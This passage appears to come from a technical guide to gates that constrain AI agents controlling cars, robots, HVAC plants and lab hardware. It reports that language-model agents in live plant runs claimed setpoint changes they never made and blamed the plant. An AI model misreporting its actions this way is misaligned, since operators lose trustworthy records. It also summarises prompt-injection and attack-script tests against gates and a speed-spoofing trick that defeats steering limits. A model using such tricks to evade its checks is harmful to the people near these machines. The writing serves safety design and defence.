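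The window in the pseudocode closes this gap. At 50 messages per second, a cap of 0.15 degrees per message allows 1.875 degrees of movement in a quarter of a second. An engineer could set W to 0.25 seconds and D to 2.25 degrees. The extra 20% allows for messages that the network has bunched together. The command then can't move by more than 2.25 degrees in any quarter-second, or 9 degrees per second in the long run, however fast the agent sends messages. Repeating the last value always passes both checks, so the agent always has a permitted command.

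openpilot's firmware for Toyotas, in versions of about the same age, combined the two kinds of limit for steering torque. The torque command could rise by 15 units per message and by 450 units per quarter-second, out of a maximum of 1,500. At the usual 100 messages per second, 15 units per message comes to 375 per quarter-second, so this window also had a 20% margin. But the firmware measured the change from a reference value that it renewed every quarter-second. A fast burst of messages that began just before a renewal and ended just after it could therefore raise the torque by up to 900 units. A sliding window, as in the pseudocode, avoids this, but the gate has to store the recent values.

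Another solution is to make the permitted change proportional to the time since the previous command. The steering limiter in ros2_control, a framework for robot controllers, uses the new position, the two previous positions and the elapsed time to limit position, velocity and acceleration. The agent can't move the steering faster by sending messages more often, because each message may then change the command by less. But if the velocity limit is 20 degrees per second and the agent sends nothing for three seconds, its next message may request a jump of 60 degrees. The gate should cap the elapsed time at about one normal message period to prevent this. The velocity and acceleration limits in ros2_control also default to NaN, which appears to mean "no limit", so an engineer who forgets to set them gets no protection.

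Both methods depend on a reliable measurement of time. If the gate used timestamps from the agent's messages, an agent could send ten commands in a millisecond, label them a second apart, and be allowed ten seconds' worth of change. This can happen without malice, because a simulator that runs faster than real time produces such timestamps. The gate can still use the agent's timestamps to reject old commands, as long as it never uses them to permit a larger change.

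The gate's clock must also never be set backwards or forwards. A computer's calendar clock jumps when it synchronises with a time server, so the gate needs a counter that only counts up. Small processors often count microseconds in 32 bits, and such a counter returns to zero about every 72 minutes. If the gate's elapsed-time calculation doesn't account for this, the gate may run correctly through an hour of testing and fail soon afterwards.

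### The watchdog

The clamps run only when a message arrives, so the watchdog has to run independently of messages. RobotPy's *MotorSafety*, a class in a Python library for competition robots, keeps a timer for each motor and restarts it whenever the program updates the motor's value. If the timer exceeds its timeout, the software stops the motor until the next update. It checks the timers after every five packets from the driver's station, nominally every 100 milliseconds. The motor can therefore run up to 100 milliseconds past its timeout, and longer if the packets slow down. A hardware timer would not depend on the packets.

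Only an accepted command should restart the watchdog. Otherwise a malfunctioning agent that sends a stream of malformed messages would keep the machine running on its last valid command. Some designs use a separate "I'm alive" message, which has a similar weakness because the part of the program that sends it may keep working after the part that computes commands has stopped.

The timeout has to be longer than the longest normal gap between commands, or the watchdog will stop a healthy machine. It also counts as detection time, because the machine keeps moving until the timeout expires. At 1.2 metres per second, Or's warehouse robot would travel 0.6 metres during a half-second timeout and then need 0.45 metres to brake. The total is 1.05 metres, so half a second is too long if an obstacle could appear one metre ahead.

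The readings that the gate relies on need the same treatment. The code from Coventry University starts each cycle with a speed and torque of zero. It replaces them with the requested values only if the brake command is off, the vehicle is in its driving state, and the latest status, torque and speed readings are recent. If a programmer forgets a case, the vehicle doesn't move. Someone has commented out a further condition, which required a recent reading from the brakes showing that they were released. Anyone who reviews a gate should look for checks that have been commented out.

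An engineer also has to decide how the machine restarts. RobotPy lets the motor run again as soon as the program updates its value. That suits a competition robot, but under the same rule an agent that is late every few seconds would make the machine lurch. For a heavy machine it's usually better to require a person to re-enable the agent. In either case the gate should reset "last" to the measured position, because the machine may have moved since the last command.

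### Clip, reject or hold

When a command breaks a limit, the gate can clip it to the nearest permitted value, reject it, or keep sending the last accepted value. Each of these responses can be dangerous on some machines. The pseudocode rejects unreadable commands and clips readable ones that break a limit.

Clipping keeps the machine responsive. Suppose the agent driving Or's robot detects an obstacle and requests braking at 3 m/s², but the gate permits only 1.6 m/s². If the gate clips the request, the robot brakes at 1.6 m/s², whereas if the gate rejects it, the robot doesn't brake until the watchdog times out or the agent sends a milder request.

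But clipping also turns nonsensical requests into valid commands. If an agent misplaces a decimal point and asks for a supply-air temperature of 180 °C instead of 18 °C, a clipping gate sets Joo and Kim's plant to its maximum of 21 °C. Whatever caused the error, the plant receives the most extreme command the limits allow. Rejecting the request is safer in such cases, and a slow plant loses almost nothing by waiting for a corrected one.

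Clipping is also risky when a command contains several numbers whose proportions matter. Suppose an agent commands a robot arm to move 10 centimetres forward and 4 centimetres up, and the gate caps each axis at 5 centimetres per step. Clipping each axis separately gives 5 forward and 4 up, so the arm climbs at 39 degrees instead of 22 and may hit a shelf that the agent had planned to pass under. Scaling both numbers by the same factor, to 5 and 2, preserves the direction.

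When a gate rejects a command, the actuator gets no new one, and the effect depends on the device. openpilot's Toyota code lets steering torque fall by at most 25 units per message because, according to a comment in the code, the RAV4's steering reports a fault if it falls by about 45. A gate that responded to a bad command by immediately setting the torque to zero could therefore switch off the steering assistance. Before choosing rejection, it's also worth finding out how long each actuator can go without a command.

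Holding the last value is harmless if the value is a position or temperature that the machine has already reached. If it's a velocity, the machine keeps moving, and if it's a torque, the machine may keep accelerating. If the command is an increment, the gate must hold the resulting position instead of resending the increment. Resending also prevents the next device's watchdog from detecting the fault, because the watchdog keeps receiving fresh messages, so the gate should resend only for a limited time.

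Whichever response the engineer chooses, the gate should log it and report it to the agent. Occasional clipping is normal, but if the gate clips an agent's commands in every cycle, the agent is probably either broken or not designed for these limits. The engineer could make a long run of clipped commands trigger the same safe reaction as when the agent stops sending commands.

### The gate in openpilot

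openpilot steers, accelerates and brakes a car through the interfaces that the manufacturer built for its own lane-keeping and cruise control. A neural network interprets the camera images and plans the path, and ordinary control software turns the plan into steering and acceleration commands. The gate is firmware on a separate microcontroller, the panda, that sits between this computer and the car's CAN bus, the network that links the car's electronic controllers.

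According to the documentation for *opendbc*, comma.ai's library for communicating with cars, the panda starts in a mode that keeps it silent on the bus. It can send messages only after the computer selects a safety mode. Some modes, including one that allows all output, are unavailable in the released firmware, so anyone who wants them has to compile and install their own version.

This arrangement suits a network that only outputs numbers, because such a network cannot select a mode or install firmware. A language-model agent that can run programs on the same computer might be able to do both. An engineer who copies the design for such an agent would have to prevent it from doing either.

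Within a safety mode, a variable named "controls_allowed" determines whether the panda passes control commands to the car. comma.ai explains the rules in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an undated post from when openpilot still ran on a device called the EON. The panda allows control commands when the driver turns on cruise control and blocks them when the driver cancels it. Pressing the brake must always block them immediately. Pressing the accelerator also blocks them in the standard version, though a setting can change this. On some cars, openpilot also reduces its steering torque when the driver turns the wheel against it.

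The firmware's rules for Fords, in a version from around 2024, show how several limits work together:

- The panda passes only five kinds of message to the car, or six if openpilot also controls speed, and among these it blocks any command that would activate Ford's separate lane-keeping function.
- The commanded curvature of the path may not exceed 0.02 per metre, which is a bend with a radius of 50 metres.
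- At 25 m/s and above, the curvature may increase by at most 0.0001 per metre with each message and decrease by at most 0.00015. At 5 m/s and below, the limits are 0.0002 and 0.000225.
- Above 10 m/s, the commanded curvature may differ from the measured curvature by at most 0.002 per metre.
- Acceleration must lie between −3.5 and 2 m/s², and openpilot may never send the signal that would disable the car's own emergency braking.

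The range limit offers little protection at high speed. Lateral acceleration is curvature times speed squared, so at 25 m/s the maximum curvature would require 12.5 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The slew limit protects the driver by capping how much the curvature can change per message. openpilot normally sends Ford's steering message 20 times per second, so curvature can grow by at most 0.002 per metre each second, which limits lateral jerk at 25 m/s to 1.25 m/s³. A car that followed such commands exactly would take about 1.7 seconds to drift one metre, longer than the 0.9 seconds that comma.ai gives for its limits in general. At 100 messages per second, the slew limit alone would allow five times the jerk.

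The limit on the difference from the measured curvature stops the command from running far ahead of the car, but it can conflict with the slew limit. If a gust or a pothole suddenly changes the car's path, the last command may be so far from the new measurement that no single permitted step can bring it back within 0.002. A gate that enforced both limits would then block every command. comma.ai's firmware instead accepts commands that move towards the measurement at a permitted rate. Anyone who combines several limits should check for states in which no command satisfies all of them.

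The limits in openpilot's control software are tighter than those in the firmware. The Toyota code, for example, caps acceleration at 1.5 m/s², while the firmware allows 2 m/s². The panda therefore blocks nothing in normal driving, and a blocked message suggests a fault. The tighter limits also let the software clip and smooth its commands in whatever way makes for good driving, while the firmware only has to decide correctly whether to pass each message.

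#### Whether safety depends on the network

In the same post, comma.ai claims that openpilot's functional safety does not depend on the neural network or anything else that runs on the EON. It invites users to change the models, the tuning and even the hardware, as long as they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. Under the rules on the company's *Safety* page, people who publish modified versions may not weaken the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive actuation. If they change the firmware's safety code, they lose the right to use openpilot's name and must keep and pass all its safety tests (described in a later section). comma.ai bans people who break these rules, and their users, from its servers.

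The claim is convincing for the limits on steering and acceleration and for the driver's ability to take over, because the firmware enforces both regardless of what the network outputs. It is less convincing for driver attention, which the other two rely on. The driver monitoring the post describes is camera-based software outside the panda, so part of the safety case does depend on the computer that runs the network.

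The claim also assumes that doing nothing is always safe. comma.ai justifies this for openpilot on the grounds that the driver must never rely on the car to take or maintain an action, so the panda can block a bad message. A driverless vehicle has nobody to take over the steering, so a gate that blocked its steering commands on a bend would send it off the road.

How well a driver can take over depends on where their hands are as well as on the limits. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* reports a test in which 61 people drove a modified Jeep Cherokee on a closed track at up to 110 km/h while the steering applied erroneous torques. Their ability to recover depended significantly on whether their hands were on the wheel, and also on how large the torque was and how quickly it rose. The effect of how quickly it rose is direct evidence that slew limits help drivers. The comma.ai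 post allows either a camera that watches the driver or a sensor that detects hands on the wheel, but the driver's reaction time is probably not the same with both. An engineer who relies on the camera should assume the reaction time of a driver whose hands are in their lap.

### When the speed reading is false

Many limits must depend on speed, because a steering angle that is normal in a car park is dangerous on a motorway. A gate that keeps lateral acceleration below a limit a must keep curvature below a/v², where v is the speed. The gate therefore needs a reliable measurement of v.

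comma.ai has warned about people who defeat this kind of limit on purpose. Many cars can park themselves, and for that purpose the power steering accepts high torques at low speed. Some experimenters wanted more steering torque on the road, so they sent the power steering false messages that the car was travelling at 5 miles per hour. At a true speed of 30 m/s, a limit of the form a/v² would then permit about 180 times the intended curvature, so in effect there would be no limit. When comma.ai tested such commands in a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip, the engineer thought the car would flip. The company warns that the wheel can turn so fast that even an attentive driver leaves the road before reacting.

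A gate outside the steering system can't fully fix this. It could limit how fast the steering angle changes, but it would have to read the angle from a sensor that its maker never intended for safety-critical use and that, according to comma.ai, often glitches. A steering controller can instead calculate the rate from how it drives its own motor. The panda also doesn't meet ASIL D, the strictest level of the car industry's safety standard, which comma.ai says power steering requires. openpilot's safety therefore depends partly on the manufacturer's limits inside the steering controller, and a false speed disables those limits.

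The obvious defence is to keep the agent from writing the signals its limits depend on. The panda doesn't pass speed messages from the agent to a Ford. It also compares speed readings from two of the car's controllers, and withdraws permission to control if they differ by more than 2 m/s. It checks a quality flag on both readings and a checksum on the main one. Without the comparison, a single reading stuck below 10 m/s would switch off the check against measured curvature and, at worst, double the permitted rate of increase.

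Speed readings that agree within 2 m/s can still contain some error. At 25 m/s, a reading that is 2 m/s too low makes an a/v² limit permit 18% more lateral acceleration. At 5 m/s, the same error nearly triples the permitted acceleration. An engineer can use the higher of the two readings, which is the cautious choice if the limit tightens with speed. If both readings come from the same wheel sensors, comparing them detects faults in transmitting the readings but not faults in the sensors.

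### Robot arms, drones and motor drives

Other machines have built-in gates whose designers made different choices, mainly because their hardware fails in different ways.

| Gate | Commands it expects | What it checks | What it does when a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot's panda | Steering and acceleration messages at rates set by the car | Message type, range, change, driver's permission | Blocks the message |
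| Franka arm controlled through libfranka | One every millisecond | Velocity, acceleration and jerk of the commanded motion | Stops the arm with an error |
| PX4 drone in offboard mode | At least two per second | Whether commands keep arriving | Leaves the mode, then lands or takes another configured action |
| Drive with IEC 61800-5-2 functions | None | Measured speed, position, acceleration or torque | Brakes the motor or removes its torque |

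libfranka is the programming library for Franka's robot arms. Because the arm expects a command every millisecond, its controller can work out velocity, acceleration and jerk from the differences between successive commands. It fills short gaps by extrapolating the motion and stops after 20 missing commands in a row. A learned policy that produces 50 commands per second therefore needs software that interpolates between them, and that software becomes part of what an engineer has to check.

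Franka's limits mostly protect the arm. The first joint of its original model may turn at up to 2.175 radians per second and accelerate at up to 15 radians per second squared, so it can reach full speed in about 0.15 seconds. A gripper 0.7 metres from the joint's axis would then be moving at 1.5 metres per second, after travelling only 11 centimetres. A person standing nearby could not react in that time. Such an arm needs a second, much tighter set of limits, derived from the time to harm, if an agent is to control it.

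PX4 is widely used flight-control software for drones. In its offboard mode, an external computer sends the setpoints. PX4 enters this mode only after receiving a steady stream of messages, and leaves it if the stream stops for longer than a user-set timeout, typically about a second. A drone flying at 10 m/s would travel 10 metres in that time. Software that uses ROS 2, a common robotics framework, sends the message that keeps the mode active separately from the setpoints. If the planner freezes, the program can therefore keep the mode active while the drone follows an old setpoint, unless the program is written to send that message only after each new setpoint.

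The international standard IEC 61800-5-2 defines safety functions for electric motor drives. "Safely limited speed", for example, monitors how fast the motor turns, and other functions monitor acceleration, position or direction. Because the drive measures the motor's actual motion, these functions also catch faults that no check on commands can detect, such as a conventional controller that has become unstable. But they react only after the motor has crossed the limit, so checking commands beforehand is still useful. The simplest reaction, "safe torque off", lets a suspended load fall unless a mechanical brake holds it.

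### Training the agent for the gate

A policy trained without the gate learns how the machine responds to unaltered commands. Once the gate is in place, a slew limit weakens and delays the policy's fast corrections. The policy may compensate by commanding larger corrections, which makes the limiter's output lag further behind the commands.

The policy may also be unable to infer the last value the gate sent if its inputs are only camera images and joint angles. After the gate clips a command, the next permitted command depends on that value, so identical inputs can lead to different outcomes. Adding the value to the policy's inputs removes the ambiguity and requires one extra number per actuator.

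One approach is to train policies whose actions rarely reach the limits. Mysore and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, trained control networks with two added penalties, one for differences between consecutive actions and one for different actions in similar states. On a real four-rotor drone, the smoother controller used almost 80% less power. Song and colleagues (2025), in *LipsNet++*, traced fluctuating actions to noisy observations and to networks whose output changes sharply when the input changes slightly. Their network has one layer that filters the observations and another that is trained not to respond too sharply.

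A policy trained to act smoothly still needs a gate that checks its commands. A smoothness penalty lowers the average change between actions, but the policy will still make a sudden movement when the reward outweighs the penalty. Even a strict bound on how much the output can change for a given change in input doesn't limit the slew rate on its own, because the input can jump, as it does when a camera loses sight of an object.

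The alternative is to put the gate's code into the simulator, so that the policy learns with the limits in place. However, all commands beyond a limit then have the same effect, so training does not discourage the policy from exceeding the limits, and it may learn to request extremes all the time. The machine might still move well, but the engineer could no longer use clipping as a sign of a fault, and a later change to the limits would change the machine's behaviour everywhere. A small penalty on the difference between the requested and the accepted command discourages these extreme requests.

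A policy that learns by imitating recorded demonstrations needs the gate's output in its training data. If the recordings contain only what a human operator requested, and the gate reduced those requests before they reached the motors, the policy will learn movements that the machine never made. Recording both the requests and the gate's output solves this. It also shows how often the limits restricted a skilled operator, which is a good early test of whether the limits are too tight.

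## Limiting the changes a language-model agent makes to setpoints

A gate for steering has to catch a bad command within a fraction of a second. A language model that manages heating or humidity works more slowly, and the controlled system may take hours to respond after the conventional controller applies a new setpoint. The main danger is that the agent changes the setpoint again before its last change has taken effect.

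The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reports that one language-model controller for chillers takes about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough for a control loop that operates on a timescale of minutes. The review also concludes that prompts alone can't enforce limits on comfort, setpoints or equipment capacity, so a gate has to enforce them.

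### Why the limits cover hours

In Joo and Kim's plant, each degree added to the supply-air setpoint eventually warms the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2 °C. If the chamber behaves as a simple system with a three-hour time constant, only about 5% of that warming happens in the ten minutes before the agent's next prompt. An agent that judged its last change by the chamber temperature would conclude that the change had done almost nothing, and would probably ask for more.

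A longer wait between changes would help, but the agent would have to wait nine hours to see 95% of a change's effect. The alternative is to let it act sooner and cap the cumulative change to the setpoint. If the chamber's temperature may drift by at most 0.8 °C, and each 1 °C change in setpoint moves it by up to 0.2 °C, the cap should be at most 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 °C. The chamber then stays within tolerance even if every change was a mistake, as long as nothing else disturbs it.

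The hourly limit depends more on supervision. If an operator checks the plant once an hour, the limit determines how much unwanted change can build up between checks.

Each setpoint needs its own limits, because some variables respond much faster than others. When Joo and Kim's agents raised the humidity setpoint, the dew point of the air leaving the chamber reached its target band in 15 to 21 minutes.

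### Which limit binds when

As an invented example, suppose a supply-air setpoint starts at 18 °C. The gate allows steps of at most 0.5 °C, at least ten minutes apart, and limits change to 2 °C in any 60 minutes and 4 °C in total. Starting at 12:00, the agent requests another 0.5 °C every ten minutes.

| Time | Setpoint | What prevents a faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:30 | Rises from 18 to 20 °C in four steps | Step size and waiting time |
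| 12:40 and 12:50 | Stays at 20 °C | Hourly limit |
| 13:00 to 13:30 | Rises to 22 °C in four steps | Step size and waiting time |
| From 13:40 | Stays at 22 °C | Cumulative limit |

At 13:00 the first setpoint change drops out of the hourly count, so the agent can continue. By 13:30 it has used its whole allowance, but the temperature of a chamber with a three-hour time constant has made only about 21% of its eventual change. If the eventual change is 0.8 °C, the thermometer shows less than 0.2 °C of it.

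Each limit prevents changes that the other three would allow. Without the step cap, a single request could use up the hour's 2 °C. Without the waiting time, four requests in the same second could use it up. Without the hourly limit, the setpoint would reach 22 °C at 13:10 instead of 13:30. Without the cumulative limit, it would keep rising by 2 °C an hour until it reached the end of its permitted range. With only a range check of 12 to 23.25 °C, which *ThermoLLM* applies to heating setpoints, a single request could move the setpoint by 11.25 °C.

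The step size and waiting time already limit changes to 3 °C an hour here, so an hourly limit of 3 °C or more would have no effect. The hourly limit also needs a sliding window, like the torque limit in the previous section. If its counter reset on the hour, an agent that began at 12:20 would finish in 70 minutes, the same as with no hourly limit.

### What the gate should count

An hourly limit can stop an agent from promptly correcting its own mistake. Suppose the agent raises the setpoint too far and tries to lower it at 12:40. If the gate adds up the sizes of all changes, the increase has used up the agent's allowance, and it can't lower the setpoint until 13:00. If the gate instead compares each request with the highest and lowest values of the past hour, like the window check in the previous section, the agent can return to the earlier setpoint at once.

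The cumulative limit would have the same problem if the gate added up every change. An agent that had raised the setpoint by 2.5 °C could then lower it by only 1.5 °C. It's better for the gate to measure how far the setpoint is from a fixed baseline. That alone would let the agent swing the setpoint up and down indefinitely, which wears out valves and compressors, so the gate should also cap how often the agent may reverse direction.

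Someone also has to decide when the cumulative count resets. Joo and Kim's software restored the baseline setpoint after every run. If a plant instead keeps the agent's last setpoint and a restart makes it the new baseline, the agent can move the setpoint another 4 °C after each restart. Only a person should be able to change the baseline. Another option is a daily allowance. Ray (2026) shows in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a deterministic gate with counters can enforce a daily total, provided a trusted clock supplies the date.

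The waiting time should run from the last accepted change. In one of Joo and Kim's runs, the gate refused the agent's request to change the drying rotor's setpoint, and ten seconds later the agent correctly raised the humidity setpoint. If refusals had restarted the waiting time, the gate would have blocked the correct request too.

### The live runs on the air-handling plant

Joo and Kim's results are valuable mainly because they come from a working plant. The review of language models in heating and cooling found that "control" in this literature mostly means making decisions in a simulator. The review mentions a hospital chiller project whose authors called it a field study, although they had evaluated it in a simulation.

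Joo and Kim told the agent its goal, but not which setpoint it could change or what the limits were, so it had to learn these from the gate's refusals. In eight runs, the goal was to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. In six runs, it was to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C counted as success. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed both tasks, and gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model, performed only the first.

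The agents reached the band in 12 of the 14 runs. Both failures were temperature runs that started on weekdays, after other people's experiments had left the chamber warmer than its equilibrium. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours. The other ended after 41 minutes, but the successful temperature runs needed 57 to 65 minutes. Joo and Kim conclude that neither failure shows whether the band was reachable.

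The four successes in the temperature task are also hard to interpret. The cumulative limit allowed the setpoint to change by at most 3 °C. After a change of that size, a simple system with the plant's stated response would need at least two hours to warm by 0.3 °C, but the chamber took about half that time. Either the chamber responds faster at first than the stated figures imply, or it was already warming.

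The cumulative limit also conflicted with the goal, because it allowed the agents to warm the chamber by only about 0.5 °C when they had been asked for 0.6 °C. This may explain some of the nine requests that the gate refused for exceeding that limit. In one temperature run, the agent kept asking for more until the gate refused five commands in a row, which ended the run. An engineer should check that the agent can reach its goal within the limits. Otherwise, the log will fill with refusals that look like misbehaviour.

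Many of the other refusals also have an innocent explanation. Of the 15 commands that named a forbidden setpoint, 11 named the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint. Blocking them was still right, since the run permitted only one setpoint. But if two setpoints need to move together, the engineer should permit both and set a joint limit.

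In at least four runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one temperature run, evidently the one in which it sent no commands, the agent reported five changes in 3 hours and 10 minutes and gave values it had supposedly read back for four of them. Both times it saw that the setpoint hadn't moved, it blamed the plant. The gate therefore has to calculate hourly and cumulative totals from its own log, and operators should use that log to determine what the agent did.

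The runs did not test the gate's check for recent human action, because nobody else wrote to the plant while the agents were working. Joo and Kim also list no refusals under the hourly limit.

### Permission and range checks on a smart lamp

Most refusals in Joo and Kim's runs concerned permission, and a study of a much simpler device suggests a similar pattern. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) describes a gate between a language model and a small microcontroller. A file for each device lists its commands, their units and ranges, and the permission each command requires.

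Yang gave five models adversarial prompts about a smart lamp with three commands, which set its brightness, changed its text label and rebooted it. He then ran the resulting 675 calls through the gate's checks. They rejected:

- all 138 calls in which a model tried to reboot the lamp without permission;
- 125 of 160 calls (78%) that followed prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text to redirect a model;
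- 11% of the calls that followed requests for out-of-range values;
- 6% of the calls that followed prompts meant to confuse units.

The last two figures look worse than they are, because the models had usually corrected the values themselves. When a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, for example, they mostly sent 100. A range check can't catch a wrong unit if the number still falls within the range. If a model sends 0.5 for "half" to a lamp that expects a percentage, the lamp goes almost dark. A step limit would catch that change if the lamp had been at 60%.

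Yang tested his own design, and in the first run the gate accepted every malicious text label and rejected only 30% of the injection calls. He then added checks on the length and pattern of text, so the 78% comes partly from fixes made for this kind of attack. An ordinary web-interface description with equivalent checks performed just as well, so the result supports checking permissions in general more than it supports this protocol.

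None of these checks limits how often or how far a value may change. Yang lists rate limits as an open question. An agent with permission to set the brightness could switch the lamp between 0 and 100% as fast as the connection allowed. That would only be a nuisance with a lamp, but similarly rapid switching could ruin a compressor.

### Agents that write whole programs

Some agents send a program that issues thousands of commands, so the gate has to check what the program will do before it starts. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate, built for a laboratory that traps charged atoms and controls them with lasers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the experiments as Python scripts.

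The gate first searches each script for forbidden constructs, then runs it in a simulator on a separate computer. The simulator records every hardware operation the script would perform, and the gate compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse with the limits for that device. If everything is within bounds, the gate issues a single-use token valid only for that exact call. A person has to approve the most sensitive operations.

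Wang and colleagues attacked the gate with 1,932 scripts. The gate caught every intended action that exceeded a limit, including actions whose values built up over the repetitions of a loop. It also approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in the set.

But the gate's protection has several gaps:

- It doesn't judge whether an experiment makes sense. A script can respect every limit and still measure nothing useful.
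- It can't vouch for scripts that decide what to do next from a measurement. The simulated light detector always reads zero, so the gate sees only one of the possible branches. It tries to recognise and reject such scripts, but a script can disguise the dependence.
- The simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the devices, and at the time of the tests a separate route could still run a file before the gate had reviewed it.

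The paper is inconsistent about how the gate treats devices that the operator hasn't listed. According to its system description, the gate blocks them and calls for human review, but according to its table of limitations, the gate lets them pass. Anyone who builds a similar gate should test this case.

Wang and colleagues' gate checks each script only on the operations it commands, which is enough for fixed limits on voltage or power. To enforce a cumulative limit, such a gate would also need to keep a running total across scripts. Otherwise, if the limit were 4 °C a day, ten scripts that each added 1 °C on the same day would all pass.

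### When an approval expires

Wang and colleagues' gate records which scripts it has approved so that it doesn't have to simulate them again. If an operator later tightens a limit, the old approvals remain valid until someone deletes them. The researchers accepted this because simulating every script again after each adjustment would take too long. A gate could avoid the problem without another simulation by storing the simulated operations with each approval and checking them against the current limits before each run.

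An approval can also become wrong when the limits stay the same but the plant changes. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner that decides to restart a conveyor. The language model takes about a second to respond, and the command may then wait for a person to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still well formed, but it would now start a conveyor that someone may be reaching into.

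The proposed solution attaches conditions to the command. The command carries the time of the decision, how long the decision stays fresh, a deadline for release, and the facts it depends on, such as "the line is running" and "the gripper is open". The gate checks all of these again just before releasing the command. An agent may leave out the most important condition, so the operator can require certain conditions for each type of command.

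The location of the last check matters more than its speed. In D'Agati and colleagues' tests, a gate that checked a copy of the plant's state always left an interval in which it could miss a pause, and it missed some that came more than 100 milliseconds after the command. Only a check inside the controller that maintained the state, in the same cycle that carried out the command, eliminated this interval.

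Even that check may not be enough if the operator pauses the line and then resumes it. The condition holds because the line is running again, but the operator may have moved the part that the agent planned to pick up. To catch this, the controller keeps a version number that increases with every change of state, and refuses any command based on an older version. The number should cover only the facts that the command depends on. When D'Agati and colleagues used one version number for everything, unrelated sensor updates cancelled valid commands and, in the worst case, all of them.

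The same idea works for setpoints. An agent could send "change 18.0 to 18.5" instead of "set 18.5", and the gate would reject the command if the setpoint was no longer 18.0. This is more precise than blocking the agent for a while after any human action, although it would not detect that a person had changed the setpoint and then changed it back.

How long an approval should last depends on how close the plant is to a limit and how quickly it is moving. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, estimate the lifetime as

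lifetime = distance to the limit / average recent change per step

Suppose humidity must stay below 7%. If it is now 6.4% and has been changing by about 0.1 percentage points a minute, an approval lasts about six minutes.

Shraga and colleagues tested the rule in five simulated computing systems, such as a sensor network and a job scheduler. They rechecked initially correct approvals eight simulation steps later. Without the rule, between 3.4% and 24.7% had become wrong, depending on the system. With it, between 0 and 1.8% had. In the one system where they also measured performance, the rule did not reduce it, whereas a fixed expiry time clearly did.

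The estimate isn't a guarantee, because it uses the average recent change and a sudden jump can be much larger. The tests also used a perfect checker to issue the approvals, so they don't show how the rule would work when a language model makes mistakes. The system also needs a fallback for when an approval expires, and Shraga and colleagues warn that holding the last action isn't always safe.

In a plant that responds over hours, a few seconds of computing hardly matter, but human approval can take all night. Suppose an agent has used 3.5 °C of its 4 °C allowance and submits three requests for another 0.5 °C each. Each request is within the limit when the gate first checks it. If an operator approves all three the next morning and the gate doesn't check again, the total reaches 5 °C. The gate therefore has to apply the hourly and cumulative limits again when it writes each value.

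These limits should not delay commands to stop. D'Agati and colleagues' system never holds back a stop because the command is old or because the state of the plant is unknown, and a stop also cancels all earlier commands for the same machine that have not yet passed their last check. Similarly, if switching off a heater is always safe, an agent that has just changed the setpoint shouldn't have to wait ten minutes to switch the heater off.

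## Limiting the agent's messages on the control network

On many machines, a stop command travels over the same network as the agent's commands, so an agent stuck in a loop could flood the network and keep the stop command from reaching the machine. Engineers call a faulty sender that fills a shared network a "babbling idiot". Broster and Burns point out in *The Babbling Idiot in Event-triggered Real-time Systems* that critics have long cited this failure as an argument against event-triggered networks, on which a device may send whenever it has something to report.

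Even messages that are harmless in themselves can fill the control network if the agent sends too many. A gate at the machine's end can't prevent this, even if it rejects every message, because the messages have already crossed the network when they reach it. A limit on network use therefore has to apply where the agent's computer connects to the network.

### What one sender can do to a CAN bus

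On a car's CAN bus, all devices share the same wires. *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis* (Davis, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how the devices take turns. A device waits until the bus is idle and then sends its message's identifier bit by bit. If two devices start together, a 0 on the wires overrides a 1, so a device that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops and tries again later. The message with the lowest identifier therefore goes first, and no other device can interrupt it once it has started.

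A message with s bytes of data and a standard identifier takes up to 55 + 10s bits. A full 8-byte message therefore takes up to 135 bits, or 270 microseconds at 500 kilobits per second. An agent that sends 100 of these per second uses 2.7% of the bus. If a bug removes the pause between messages, the same agent can send about 3,700 per second. If its identifier is also lower than every other device's, the agent gets the bus every time, and no other device can send anything. *FAV-NSS* (2025), a paper on testing defences for car networks, illustrates this with a flood that keeps a message from the body controller from reaching the engine controller.

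Priority makes a large difference to a stop message. Suppose every message is full length, and only the agent may have a higher priority than the stop message:

| The agent's messages | Longest time until the stop message has arrived |
|---|---|
| Lower priority than the stop message, no limit on rate | 0.54 ms |
| Higher priority, bursts of at most 5 messages, 100 per second in the long run | 1.89 ms |
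| Higher priority, no limit on rate | No bound |

In the first row, the stop message waits 0.27 ms for a message already being sent, then takes 0.27 ms to send. In the second row, it also waits for five of the agent's messages.

Giving the agent's messages a low priority is an easy and effective defence, and engineers should use it whenever they can. But CAN doesn't check which computer sends which identifier, so a malfunctioning or compromised computer can send messages with any priority. The agent's computer should therefore reach the bus only through a gateway that allows a fixed set of identifiers, as openpilot's panda does.

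The stop message should also come from a different device than the agent's commands. Davis and colleagues warn that some CAN controllers don't always send their most urgent waiting message first. If the stop message shared such a controller with the agent's commands, it could wait behind a queue of lower-priority commands.

Davis and colleagues found that the standard method for calculating these waiting times, which dates from 1994 and had been used in commercial tools for car makers, can underestimate them on a busy bus. In their example, three messages each take 1 ms to send. Message A repeats every 2.5 ms, and messages B and C every 3.5 ms. The old method gave C, which has the lowest priority, a worst-case time of 3 ms, within its deadline of 3.25 ms. But because nothing can interrupt C's first transmission, it delays the next A and B, which then delay the second C to 3.5 ms, past its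 deadline. The example bus was 97% busy. On a bus with plenty of spare capacity, a busy spell ends before the message is due again, and the old method gives the right answer. This is another reason to cap the agent's share of the bus well below its capacity.

### Guardians that disconnect the sender

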